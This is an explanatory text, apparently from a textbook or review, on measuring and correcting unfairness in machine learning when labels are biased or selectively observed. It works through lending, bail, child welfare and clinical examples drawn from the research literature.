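Suppose the bank enforces equal opportunity on its loan files. It can raise group a's recorded true positive rate to 80% by also approving a random 224 of that group's 400 middle scorers. Among all applicants, the rule then approves 70% of group a's repayers and 48% of group b's. Alternatively, the bank can turn away a random 95 of group b's 300 high scorers. Both recorded rates are then 55%, but among all applicants the rule approves 48% of group a's repayers and 33% of group b's. Both corrections lower the approval rate of group b's repayers relative to group a's, even though the officers had already treated group b more strictly.

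*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) analyses when this happens. Once the recorded rates are equal, the remaining gap between the groups depends on how far each recorded rate is from the true one. In the bank's first correction, the files overstate the true positive rate by 10 points for group a and by 32 points for group b, which leaves a gap of 22 points.

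Kallus and Zhou trace the difference to what they call "disparate benefit of the doubt". The officers gave loans to creditworthy members of group a even when their scores were middling, but demanded high scores from most members of group b. Creditworthy people in the files therefore have higher scores than creditworthy people in general, and this gap is larger in group b. As a result, thresholds fitted to the files are too strict for group b. In a simulation with 100,000 loan applicants, every rule that equalized the recorded true positive rates at a level between 58% and 95% put the underprivileged group at a disadvantage.

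Kallus and Zhou also tested the idea on records of Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York police policy of stopping and searching pedestrians. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon, using records of people whom officers had stopped on suspicion of having one, and imagined the police using the model to choose whom to stop. The favourable outcome here is innocence, so equal opportunity means that innocent people of every race are equally likely to be left alone. They adjusted the model to satisfy each criterion in the stop records, then estimated its error rates for the whole city by reweighting the records to match the racial makeup of each police precinct.

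| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Equal opportunity, stop records | Equal opportunity, whole city | Equalized odds, stop records | Equalized odds, whole city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |

Under equalized odds, the model would also miss 22% of white people who carried a weapon illegally, but only 15% of Black people and 12% of white Hispanic people who did.

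Kallus and Zhou's citywide figures depend on the strong assumption that, within each precinct and race, residents and the people whom the police stopped are alike in every other respect, including 30 indicators of why an officer was suspicious. Officers presumably stop people who seem more suspicious than their neighbours, so the true rates could be quite different.

Reweighting works better when the decision maker has files on everyone who applied. The bank could count each of the 120 loans to group b's middle scorers 3.3 times (400/120), which would lower that group's recorded true positive rate from 80% to 55%, the same as group a's. But nobody who scored 0.2 got a loan, so the bank cannot reweight that group, and the audit cannot recover the true figure of 48%. Reweighting also fails if the officers relied on something missing from the files, such as an interview.

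*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail with selective labels, even when the files contain everything relevant. It proposes using the experts' decisions as labels where the experts consistently agree. With this method, the bank would record everyone who scored 0.2 as a defaulter, which would be wrong for 60 people in each group. If the officers had agreed because of a shared prejudice, the new labels would copy it, as the program at St George's copied the selection panel.

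### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Judges notice things about defendants that no file contains. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced contraction, a way to compare a model with human judges despite this. It requires judges who differ in how many defendants they release, and a court that assigns cases to them at random, so that each judge sees similar defendants.

Suppose two judges each get 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900. The strict judge releases 700, and 84 of them fail to return to court. To test a model at the strict judge's release rate, a researcher takes the lenient judge's 900 released defendants and removes the 200 whom the model considers riskiest. The court knows whether each of the remaining 700 returned. If 63 of them failed to return, the model did better than the strict judge.

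Contraction cannot test a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge, and it assumes that the model would also jail the 100 people that judge jailed. It also does not measure equalized odds, because the true positive rate depends on how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate what is missing. For decisions that people have already made, an auditor needs only one extra number per group, which is the share of the whole group that would have the good outcome. In the lending example,

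share of repayers who got a loan = share who got a loan × share of borrowers who repaid / share of all applicants who would repay

For group b this is 42% × 71% / 50% = 60%. The files contain everything except the 50%.

Differences in leniency between decision makers can help estimate how many applicants would repay if everyone received a loan. Suppose the bank randomly assigns group b's applicants to two officers, who both lend to the highest-scoring applicants first. One lends to 30% of them, and 80% of those borrowers repay. The other lends to 70%, and 63% repay. Extending a straight line through these two points to an officer who lends to everyone gives a repayment rate of about 50%, which is the true rate in this example. But if the more lenient officer had lent to only 42%, of whom 71% repaid, the line would have given about 30%. The estimate is therefore more trustworthy when some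 decision makers approve nearly everyone.

Arnold and colleagues estimated the risk of pretrial misconduct for White and Black defendants. They found that two-thirds of the difference in release rates came from judges releasing White defendants more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The remaining third reflected differences in misconduct risk. They also found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race to predict risk. If the definition of misconduct relies partly on arrests, errors in arrest records also affect these results.

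An algorithm is harder to audit than a judge because it may recommend releasing people whom the judges jailed. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* shows that four numbers are enough for this audit: the average qualification of each group (here, the share who would not commit misconduct) and, within each group, the covariance between qualification and the algorithm's recommendation.

Economists call a random influence of this kind an instrumental variable, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the same idea to train and test classifiers. Besides random assignment, the usual analysis requires that a judge affects the defendant's later behaviour only through the release decision, which would not hold if the judge also sent reminders of court dates. The analysis also requires that a stricter judge jails everyone a more lenient judge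 would jail, which fails if one judge is harsh on drug cases and another on assaults.

Statisticians are still improving these comparisons. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes how Ben-Michael and colleagues clarified the heuristics that evaluators use under selective labels, developed more efficient estimates, and applied them to a real criminal justice setting.

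### Filling in the missing outcomes

A bank can also train a second model to predict whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, the resulting error in each group's estimated repayment rate is the model's average error on the refused applicants, multiplied by the share of the group that the bank refused. The officers in the example refused 30% of group a and 58% of group b. If the second model overestimates the chance of repayment by 10 points for every refused applicant, the bank will estimate repayment rates of 53% for group a and 56% for group b, when the true rate is 50% for both. The error is larger for group b because the bank relies on the model for more of that group.

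To guarantee that the true gap stays below a given limit, Valdrighi and colleagues require the measured gap and the gap caused by these errors to each stay below half that limit. They estimate the errors from people whom earlier versions of the policy accepted, so their algorithm approves some applicants partly to learn about similar people. In simulations based partly on real data, the algorithm was about as fair and as profitable as a version given every outcome.

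Another approach is to work out how much can be learned from the available labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does this for the fairness–accuracy frontier, the set of best achievable combinations of the two. A bank that wants to know how much profit it would lose by adopting a fairer rule may get only a range.

### When the decision changes the outcome

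When a tutored pupil passes an exam, the recorded outcome does not show whether she would have passed without tutoring. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of decision by what a model has to predict. A bank granting an opportunity needs to predict how an applicant would behave with a loan, while a school offering tutoring to reduce a risk needs to predict what would happen to a pupil without it.

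*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes a class in which tutoring clashes with the girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone with a tutor passes. Suppose there are 50 boys and 50 girls, 20 of each would fail without help, and the school tutors 10 of those 20 boys. A model that perfectly predicts who needs help flags 20 boys and 20 girls, but the 10 tutored boys pass and are recorded as false positives. The recorded false positive rate is therefore 25% for boys (10 of the 40 who pass) and zero for girls. An auditor comparing these rates would call the model unfair to boys, even though the rates differ only because some boys were tutored.

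Coston and colleagues therefore define the error rates on Y⁰, the outcome that a person would have without the intervention:

counterfactual true positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 1)

counterfactual false positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 0)

Counterfactual equalized odds requires both to be equal across groups, and the perfect model in the tutoring example satisfies it.

Estimating these rates requires three assumptions. Helping one person must not change another's outcome. The data must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and nobody can test whether they do. And every kind of person must have had some chance of going without the intervention.

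Let D be 1 for people who received the intervention and 0 for the others, g(X) the estimated chance of receiving it for someone with features X, and s₀(X) a model's estimate of that person's risk without it. For each person, the auditor computes

v = s₀(X) + (1 − D)/(1 − g(X)) × (Y − s₀(X))

For people who received the intervention, the second term is zero and v is the model's estimate. For the others, the second term corrects the estimate using the actual outcome, with more weight for people who were likely to receive the intervention. If a person had a 75% chance of receiving it but did not, the correction is multiplied by four. The counterfactual true positive rate is the sum of v over the people whom the audited model flags, divided by the sum of v over everyone. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because it gives the right answer in large samples if either g or s₀ is correct.

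Coston and colleagues tested the criteria on 100,000 artificial cases. Without treatment, 40% of people in each group would have a bad outcome. Treatment helped both groups equally, but 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other. The researchers then adjusted the scores of a suitable model to equalize the recorded error rates. The rates below are averages of the scores, not counts of yes-or-no predictions.

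| | False negative rate, recorded | False negative rate, counterfactual | False positive rate, recorded | False positive rate, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often treated, before | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Seldom treated, before | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Often treated, after | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Seldom treated, after | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The adjustment equalized the recorded rates but left the counterfactual rates unequal. This disadvantaged the seldom-treated group, because the adjusted scores miss more of its members who need treatment. Coston and colleagues prove that equalized odds on recorded outcomes also holds for Y⁰ only if a balance condition is met, and they see no reason to expect that in practice. The condition could fail if decision makers favour one group among people with equal need, or if the intervention works better for one group.

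They also studied over 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate a family. The outcome was another call about the family within six months. A model trained on all cases looked better against the recorded outcomes than a model trained only on families the county had not investigated. The doubly robust estimates reversed this ranking. The second model also seemed poorly calibrated by race when judged by the recorded outcomes, because the county investigated Black families more often and the investigations lowered their recorded risk. It was well calibrated for both races according to the doubly robust estimates.

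Some evidence for the reversal does not depend on those estimates. Of the children whom social workers later placed outside the home, the first model would have screened out nearly half, while the second would have flagged 73% for investigation. But placement also reflects social workers' judgement, so this check favours a model that agrees with them. The second assumption is doubtful too, since Guerdan and colleagues note that social workers may weigh details that callers give by phone but the model does not receive.

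*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends doubly robust methods to a population with no outcome data yet, such as patients at a hospital considering a model from elsewhere. It too assumes that recorded features explain who received a label.

### Accurate labels for the wrong question

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that a model can look more accurate than it is even when its labels are perfect. In the main example, from the 1990s, Rich Caruana and other researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at highest risk. One model learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because doctors often sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that followed the model would have given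 these patients lower priority.

The doctors wanted to know how likely patients were to die if all of them received the same care. The death records were accurate, but they showed deaths under the care that each patient actually got. Tal calls this kind of mismatch target specification bias. Better records would not correct it, because the patients never all received the same care. In contrast, a better test could correct a missed diagnosis, and a hospital that uses spending as a proxy for illness could switch to another label.

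This bias can also hide unfairness. Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma. It kills only 5% of patients with asthma because they receive intensive care, but would kill 20% of them under ordinary care. A model trained on recorded deaths will give asthma patients the lowest risk scores. If asthma is more common in one group, a hospital that uses these scores to decide whom to send home will wrongly send home more of that group, even though the scores are calibrated to recorded deaths in both groups.

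Tal considers the objection that machine learning models are only meant to predict what happens in the real world. A developer can make that limited claim, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs a different prediction. Tal compares this to timekeeping, where the official second is defined for a caesium atom free of all disturbance. No laboratory can produce those conditions, so physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal and include this in its stated accuracy. Tal wants developers of medical models to do the same.

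"The same care" is still vague, because a patient's risk at home differs from the risk on a ward. Under Coston and colleagues' definition, the hospital must name a baseline, which for admission would naturally be sending the patient home. But if doctors admitted every asthma patient, there would be no data on what happens to such patients at home, and the third assumption would fail.

### What random decisions cost

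Random decisions would solve both problems, because the people who received each decision would be a representative sample of everyone. The bank could lend to 30 randomly chosen people from group b who scored 0.2. It should expect about 24 defaults, and would learn the repayment rate of such applicants to within about 14 percentage points. Lending to all 300 would measure the rate precisely, but about 240 would default, which would hurt the borrowers as well as the bank.

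To observe the outcomes that its decisions hide, a court would have to release a random selection of the defendants its judges consider dangerous, and the possible victims have not agreed to that risk. Jailing people at random would reveal nothing about how they would behave if released. A child welfare agency would have to leave some alarming calls uninvestigated. In the pneumonia case, doctors would have to withhold special treatment from patients with asthma, and Tal notes that such an experiment may be neither ethical nor legal.

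Studies of judges' leniency avoid these costs by using the existing random assignment of cases to judges. They work only because similar defendants are treated differently depending on which judge they get, so a court that made its judges more consistent would leave these studies with less evidence. They are also most informative about the defendants on whom judges disagree. Similarly, a bank that experiments only with applicants just below its threshold loses less money but learns little about applicants with much lower scores, such as 0.2.

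## Whether fairness constraints or corrected labels repair the error

Random decisions yield better labels, but they cost money and sometimes hurt people. An organization that has only a flawed record has two cheaper options. It can train a model on the flawed labels under a fairness constraint, hoping the constraint cancels the bias, or it can estimate the errors in the labels and correct for them. Researchers have proved that both can work and shown that both can do harm. These results are compatible because they assume different kinds of error, and an organization can seldom tell from the recorded data which kind it has.

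### Accuracy measured on biased labels

A constraint cannot improve how well a model fits its training labels, because unconstrained training could have chosen the same model. Many researchers therefore hold that fairness reduces accuracy, which is true of accuracy on the recorded labels but may not be true of accuracy on the true outcomes. In the clinic whose doctors miss half of the sick women, a model that reproduces the record is 100% accurate on the record and 90% accurate on the disease, while a perfect predictor of the disease is only 90% accurate on the record.

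Wick and colleagues (2019) called the trade-off between fairness and accuracy a false notion. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), they added growing amounts of label bias and selection bias to a dataset and scored six models on both a biased and an unbiased test set. *ABCFair* (2024) made a similar comparison on a school performance dataset that has both kinds of label. Fairer models were less accurate when scored on the biased labels but more accurate when scored on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a firm that compares methods on biased labels, as is usual, may pick a bad one.

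*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that if past unfairness shaped the labels, the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is only a trade-off between fairness and unfairness. This weakens the objection that fairness constraints reduce accuracy, but it does not show that a constraint leads to the right model, because many models, including bad ones, satisfy any given constraint.

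### When equal opportunity recovers the best classifier

*Recovering from Biased Data* gives conditions under which training with an equal opportunity constraint finds the best possible classifier. Blum and Stangl assume that this classifier has a separate rule for each of two groups, a and b, and approves the same share of both. Each person's true outcome differs from the classifier's prediction at random, with the same probability η, so the true base rates are equal. A biased process then alters only group b's data. It may drop some of b's positives or negatives, and it labels a share v of the remaining positives as negative, regardless of their features.

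Suppose η is 20% and v is 50%. Of the people in group b whom the best classifier would approve, 80% are truly positive but only 40% have a positive label, so unconstrained training makes the fewest recorded errors by rejecting everyone in group b. Under equal opportunity, however, a true positive rate of zero in group b requires a rate of zero in group a, where the labels are correct. If group b is a quarter of the population, 70% of all the people whom the best classifier would approve have a positive label (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%). Rejecting all of them would therefore produce more recorded errors than approving them.

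The theorem has two conditions, both about the two groups taken together. Among the people whom the best classifier approves, positive labels must outnumber negative ones. Among those it rejects, negative labels must outnumber positive ones. If the process only flips labels, the first condition is

(1 − m)(1 − 2η) + m[(1 − η)(1 − 2v) − η] > 0

where m is group b's share of the population. In the example, the left side is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. If group b is at most a third of the population and η is below 25%, both conditions hold however many positives the process flips or drops, as long as some remain.

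The proof has three steps:

- The best classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data, because the process hits b's positives at random and those that keep their labels are a representative sample.
- Any rival that both rejects some people whom the best classifier approves and approves some whom it rejects can be improved. Undoing part of each change keeps the true positive rate the same and lowers the recorded error.
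- The remaining rivals depart from the best classifier in one direction only, and by the same amount in both groups. Recorded error changes in a straight line with that amount, so the lowest error must lie at one end of the line. The ends are the best classifier, approving everyone and rejecting everyone, and the two conditions exclude the last two.

Other methods recover the best classifier in fewer cases:

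| | b's positives missing from the files | b's positives labelled negative | Both, with negatives possibly missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works | Works | Works |
| Equalized odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Extra weight on b's positives | Works | Works | Can fail |

Demographic parity fails when positive examples are missing from the data. If the best classifier approves half of each group and half of group b's positives are missing, it approves only a third of the remaining records in group b but still half of group a, so the constraint excludes it. Blum and Stangl consider demographic parity inadequate for flipped labels too. But flipping labels does not change whom a classifier selects, so the best classifier still satisfies the constraint.

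### When the same constraint does harm

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* gives an example in which an equal opportunity constraint ruins a perfect classifier. Group a has 100 people, all correctly labeled, and group b has 400. Half of each group is truly positive, and the features perfectly predict which half. In group b, however, 70% of the truly negative people are labeled positive.

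The perfect classifier approves all the recorded positives in group a but only 200 of the 340 in group b, or 59%, so it violates the constraint. A model that applies one rule to both groups has the same true positive rate, T, and false positive rate, F, in each when measured against the true labels. The mixture formulas give it a recorded true positive rate of T in group a and πT + (1 − π)F in group b, where π, the share of recorded positives who are truly positive, is 200/340. These are equal only if T equals F, which means that the model approves people who are truly positive and people who are truly negative equally often. It is then right about only half of group a, whose labels were never wrong.

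Wang, Liu and Levy prove the same result for two otherwise identical groups when one has errors in both directions at equal rates. They also tested it on the Adult census data by flipping 30% of the women's labels in both directions and leaving the men's alone. Equalizing the recorded true positive rates lowered accuracy from 80% to 73% for men and from 92% to 88% for women. The false positive rate rose from 47% to 84% for men and from 53% to 78% for women. (The accuracies make sense only if "positive" means earning $50,000 or less, so the constrained model classed most high earners as low earners.)

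A fairness constraint can also make a model look fair when it isn't. In another example from Wang, Liu and Levy, a quarter of group b's labels are wrong, and a model finds 50% of the recorded positives in each group. Under the correct labels, it finds 50% of the positives in group a and 67% in group b.

The examples here differ from Blum and Stangl's theorem mainly in the direction of the errors. Their biased process only hides positives, which leaves the recorded true positive rate correct, while the examples label some negatives as positive. If the first example had 70% of b's positives labelled negative instead, the perfect classifier would find 100% of the recorded positives in both groups and pass.

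The theorem also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the features and that the best classifier is itself fair. The second assumption fails if the groups truly differ as they did in the lending example, where the more accurate rule approved 80% of one group's repayers and 40% of the other's. Equal opportunity would exclude that rule even if the labels were perfect. A clinic that trusts every diagnosis but suspects missed cases therefore has some reason to try equal opportunity, but a platform whose annotators make errors in both directions, missing attacks and flagging harmless posts, does not.

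### Undoing the errors with arithmetic

Someone who knows how often the labels are wrong can correct an audit directly. The mixture formulas are two equations in T and F, and solving them gives

T = [(1 − ρ) × recorded true positive rate − (1 − π) × recorded false positive rate] / (π − ρ)

F = [π × recorded false positive rate − ρ × recorded true positive rate] / (π − ρ)

where ρ is the share of recorded negatives who are hidden positives. For the clinic's women, π is 1, ρ is 0.25 and the recorded rates are 0.80 and 0.35. T is then 0.75 × 0.80 / 0.75 = 0.80, and F is (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.20, the same as for men. The correction removes the false alarm about the tool.

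The formulas assume, as before, that the tool picks sick women equally often whether or not a doctor has diagnosed them. They also magnify sampling error when the labels are poor. With π = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4, a 2-point error in the recorded true positive rate becomes a 6-point error in T.

Training can be corrected in a similar way. If doctors diagnose a share r of the sick and a share w of the healthy, Wang, Liu and Levy replace the usual penalty for a wrong prediction with a combination of two penalties. L₁ is the penalty the model would incur if the person were sick, and L₀ the penalty if the person were healthy:

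penalty for a diagnosed person = [(1 − w)L₁ − (1 − r)L₀] / (r − w)

penalty for an undiagnosed person = [rL₀ − wL₁] / (r − w)

For the clinic's women, r is 0.5 and w is 0, so each diagnosed woman counts as two sick women minus one healthy one. The 200 diagnosed women therefore count as 400 sick women minus 200 healthy ones. Adding the 800 undiagnosed women, who each count as one healthy woman, gives the correct totals of 400 sick and 600 healthy.

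Their second method, peer loss, subtracts the penalty a model would receive on labels drawn at random from the same group. If half of each group is positive, the method needs only r − w for each group. To estimate the error rates, they used the technique used in the audit of image outlines, which finds labels that conflict with a preliminary model's confident predictions.

The models in the table were trained under equalized odds on labels flipped at different rates in each group, then tested on the original labels. The table shows the largest gap in true or false positive rates between any two groups, in percentage points. The last two columns use estimated error rates.

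| Dataset and number of groups | Original labels | Flipped labels | Corrected penalty | Peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| COMPAS, any arrest, 2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| COMPAS, any arrest, 4 | 5.9 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| COMPAS, violence, 4 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 0.7 |
| German credit, 2 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 11.1 | 1.6 |
| Law school, 2 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Peer loss narrowed the gap in every row, while the corrected penalty widened it in two. One weakness is that the constraints use Wang, Liu and Levy's formulas for the true rates, which assume the prediction is unrelated to the truth among people with the same label. For the clinic's women, those formulas would give T = 57.5% and F = 35% instead of 80% and 20%. The experiments flipped labels regardless of the features, so the clinic's formulas would have suited them better.

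Correcting labels that are already right can make a model less fair and less accurate. When Wang, Liu and Levy ran both methods on the Adult data without flipping any labels, the gap grew from 0.5 points to 3.5 and 3.8, and accuracy fell from 84% to 77% and 81%. The original labels may contain errors of their own, which would make this comparison less clear, but Wang, Liu and Levy also warn that "correcting" accurate labels could increase inequality.

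### One record, many possible truths

The arithmetic is easy once π and ρ are known, but the record does not contain them. The clinic's recorded base rates of 40% and 20% fit either a world where doctors miss half of the sick women or, as noted earlier, one where women get the disease half as often. Here are these and some other possibilities, assuming that every diagnosis is correct and the tool picks 80% of all sick women:

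| Hidden positives among the 800 undiagnosed women | Share of women who are sick | Tool's false positive rate for women |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 35% |
| 100 | 30% | 29% |
| 200 | 40% | 20% |
| 300 | 50% | 8% |
| 350 | 55% | 0% |

Each row produces the same records. There cannot be more than 350 hidden positives, because the tool would then have picked more undiagnosed women than it did. Within that limit, the tool may pick healthy women at a higher, equal or lower rate than healthy men. Data from more patients would make the recorded rates more precise but would not show which row is correct.

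*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* points out that existing methods for mitigating label bias require either true labels or knowledge of the bias, although label bias mainly arises where true labels are impossible or expensive to get. Every correction relies on information or assumptions from outside the recorded labels, so the user needs to know what they are.

### Corrections that assume the groups are alike

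The simplest choice is to assume equal base rates. Blum and Stangl do this when they weight group b's positives more heavily until the weighted ratio of positives to negatives matches group a's. In the clinic, each diagnosed woman would count 2.67 times, since 200 × 2.67 / 800 equals the men's ratio of 400 / 600. If women really are sick half as often as men, this introduces a bias. A woman with a true risk of 30% would get a score of 53%.

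Equal recorded base rates do not prove that the labels are right. In one of Blum and Stangl's examples, a quarter of each group is positive. Suppose group b has 100 positives and 300 negatives, but the files omit 200 of the negatives, and half of the positives have a negative label. The files then contain 50 recorded positives and 150 recorded negatives, so the recorded base rate is still a quarter. The reweighting therefore changes nothing, although half of b's positives are mislabelled.

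Jiang and Nachum (2020) generalize the idea in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*. They acknowledge that nobody can learn the true labels from biased ones without further assumptions. They therefore assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness criterion, and that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows, by a standard measure of distance between probabilities. If the criterion is demographic parity, these assumptions imply that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group.

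Their algorithm reverses this factor without changing any label. It trains a model and compares each group's selection rate with the overall rate. If a group's rate is too low, the algorithm gives more weight to that group's positives and less to its negatives, then retrains the model. It repeated this 100 times in the experiments.

The assumption about odds describes some labellers better than others. A person who is certain to be sick has infinite odds, which no finite factor can change, so the method assumes that doctors never miss such a person. This is reasonable for doctors who hesitate over borderline patients, but not for doctors who miss half of all sick women at random, since they would halve the recorded risk of every woman, including those who are certain to be sick.

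In one test, Jiang and Nachum changed 20% of the training labels in a standard set of handwritten digits to "2", then gave their method the correct outside information that 2s should make up 10% of the predictions. Accuracy on the true labels was 97.0%, compared with 88.2% without correction and 97.9% with correct training labels. On five common fairness datasets, their method had the smallest measured unfairness in 15 of 20 comparisons. Those tests used the recorded labels for scoring, so they cannot show whether the method recovered the true ones.

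"Reweighting" refers to methods with different aims. *How to be fair?* found that the version used in Wick and colleagues' experiment corrected selection bias but not label bias.

*GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) presents a newer method that changes the labels themselves. It gives each label a suspicion score, which is higher if people with similar features have the opposite label (60% of the score), if a preliminary model is unsure about the person (20%), and if flipping the label would bring the groups' positive rates closer together (20%). Before comparing labels, the method links each person to the ten most similar people and strengthens links within tight clusters. It then flips the highest-scoring labels until each group's positive rate is within 5% of the overall rate.

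For the clinic, the overall rate is 30%, so the allowed range is 28.5% to 31.5%. The method would mark 85 undiagnosed women as sick and 85 diagnosed men as healthy. All the men's diagnoses were correct, so changing their labels is harmful even if doctors missed half of the sick women. In that case, at least 115 of the women they missed would still have the wrong label.

Sulaiman and Roy tested the method on a million applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent, with applicants grouped by age. With 5% of the older group's labels flipped, a model trained on the corrected labels ranked a fraudulent application above an honest one 87% of the time, compared with 81% for an earlier correction method. With 20% flipped, the figures were 80% and 75%. But they followed the earlier method's tests in shuffling the applicants' ages first, which made fraud equally common in both age groups,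 as the method assumes. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well the method works when fraud rates differ between groups.

### Corrections that use measured error rates

Measuring the label errors gives a better basis for choosing among the possible truths. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, build such measurements into the model. A Bayesian measurement model treats the true outcome as unknown, describes how it produces the recorded label, and starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown error rates. The data then update the prior where they are informative about those rates.

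Mikhaeil and colleagues' main example is diabetes in the United States, where another study estimated that 29% of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. In their model, each person has an unobserved severity. A person has diabetes if the severity is above zero, but is diagnosed only above a higher threshold, and that threshold is higher for the uninsured. They set the two diagnosis thresholds to reproduce the estimated rates and assumed that nobody has a false diagnosis.

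The survey they used also measured blood sugar, so they could check the predictions against who actually had the disease. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and adding insurance status as a feature made this worse for the uninsured. The measurement model's risks were close to the true ones in both groups. Overall accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, but a model trained on the true labels reached 86.1%, so there was little more to gain. The two shares came from nearly the same years as the survey, which is better outside information than most organizations have.

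The same approach shows exactly what is missing for crime. In a simplified model from Mikhaeil and colleagues, let X be the level of policing in a neighbourhood:

offending = βX + other causes

arrests = αX + γ × offending + chance

Substituting the first line into the second shows that the overall dependence of arrests on policing is α + βγ. Arrest data can determine this sum but not α and β separately. With γ = 0.4, a sum of 0.48 fits α = 0.4 and β = 0.2. It also fits α = 0.48 and β = 0, where offending is unrelated to policing, and α = 0.2 and β = 0.7, where the relation is strong. If the analyst's prior for β is wrong, the model's errors will vary with the level of policing. Mikhaeil and colleagues conclude that assumptions about crime will always skew predictions of crime from arrests. They recommend varying the unknown values to see how much the predictions change, much as in the sensitivity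 analysis of COMPAS.

For diseases, an organization can often get the missing information. Sulaiman and Roy describe work by Tjandra and Wiens (2023), who have a clinical expert check the labels of a small subset of patients and use the checked labels to learn the pattern of errors. Suppose the clinic gives a reliable test to 100 randomly chosen undiagnosed women, and 25 are sick. The share of hidden positives is then probably between 17% and 33%, which puts the tool's false positive rate for women between about 12% and 26%. The 100 tests are therefore enough to rule out the 35% in the original audit.

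### Collecting more data

Gathering more training data is a standard remedy for unfair models, and it works when the problem is too few examples. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, tested what happens when the new labels have the same bias as the old ones. They used active learning, in which a model chooses which cases people label next. Three of their five methods also tried to improve fairness, for example by picking more cases from whichever group the model currently predicted worse.

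In the first experiment, which used the Adult data, Li and colleagues supposed that the outcome of interest was something like the income a person's skills deserve. They simulated it by relabelling some low-earning women as positive until women's positive rate matched men's. They trained the models on the original income labels, starting with 10 labelled people and acquiring labels for up to 200 more, then tested them on both the original and the simulated labels.

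Predictions were more accurate for women than for men on the recorded labels, and the gap shrank as data accumulated under a method designed for fairness. On the simulated true labels, they were less accurate for women, and both this gap and the gap in true positive rates grew. The other four methods showed a similar pattern. Few women in the records have high incomes, so a model that learns to predict low incomes for women looks accurate. A method that prioritizes the group with the lower measured accuracy would have focused on men.

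The second experiment used 1,471 tweets, each labelled by about ten people. To create a bad case, Li and colleagues kept only the label from the annotator whose accuracy differed most between dialects. As the model acquired more labels, the measured accuracy gap between African American English and other tweets approached zero, while the gap on their "gold standard" labels grew. The gold standard labels come from the set of 25,000 tweets in which Sap and colleagues had already found that annotators called tweets in African American English offensive more often, so the experiment compares bad labels with better ones rather than with the truth.

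### Adding more features

Developers often give a model every available feature, expecting training to ignore the useless ones. If the label errors are unrelated to everything else, extra features generally help predict the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show how extra features can make those predictions worse when the errors are systematic.

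Suppose two people each have three past arrests. One lives where police make an arrest for 60% of offences, and the other where they make one for 20%, so the first has probably committed 5 offences and the second 15. Suppose also that people's future offending falls halfway between their own past and a general average of 10. The first person will then commit 7.5 offences and the second 12.5, but at the same arrest rates the first can expect 4.5 arrests and the second 2.5. A model that predicts arrests will use the neighbourhood to rate the first person as riskier, although that person will offend less. If the model had no information about the neighbourhood, it would rate them equally.

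The general condition concerns a feature Z and the other features X. A developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it is positively related to the recorded label and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. This rule requires the model's prediction to depend on Z in a straight line. A broader result covers other models:

squared error with Z − squared error without Z = V − 2C

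The errors with and without Z are both measured against the true outcome. V is how much Z improves the prediction of the recorded label, and it is never negative. C is the average covariance, among people with the same X, between the true outcome and the prediction of the model that uses both X and Z. If the labels are correct, C equals V and adding Z lowers the error by V. Adding Z increases the error whenever C is less than half of V. So a feature can increase the error even if it moves predictions in the right direction, when its relationship to the true outcome is much weaker than its relationship to the label.

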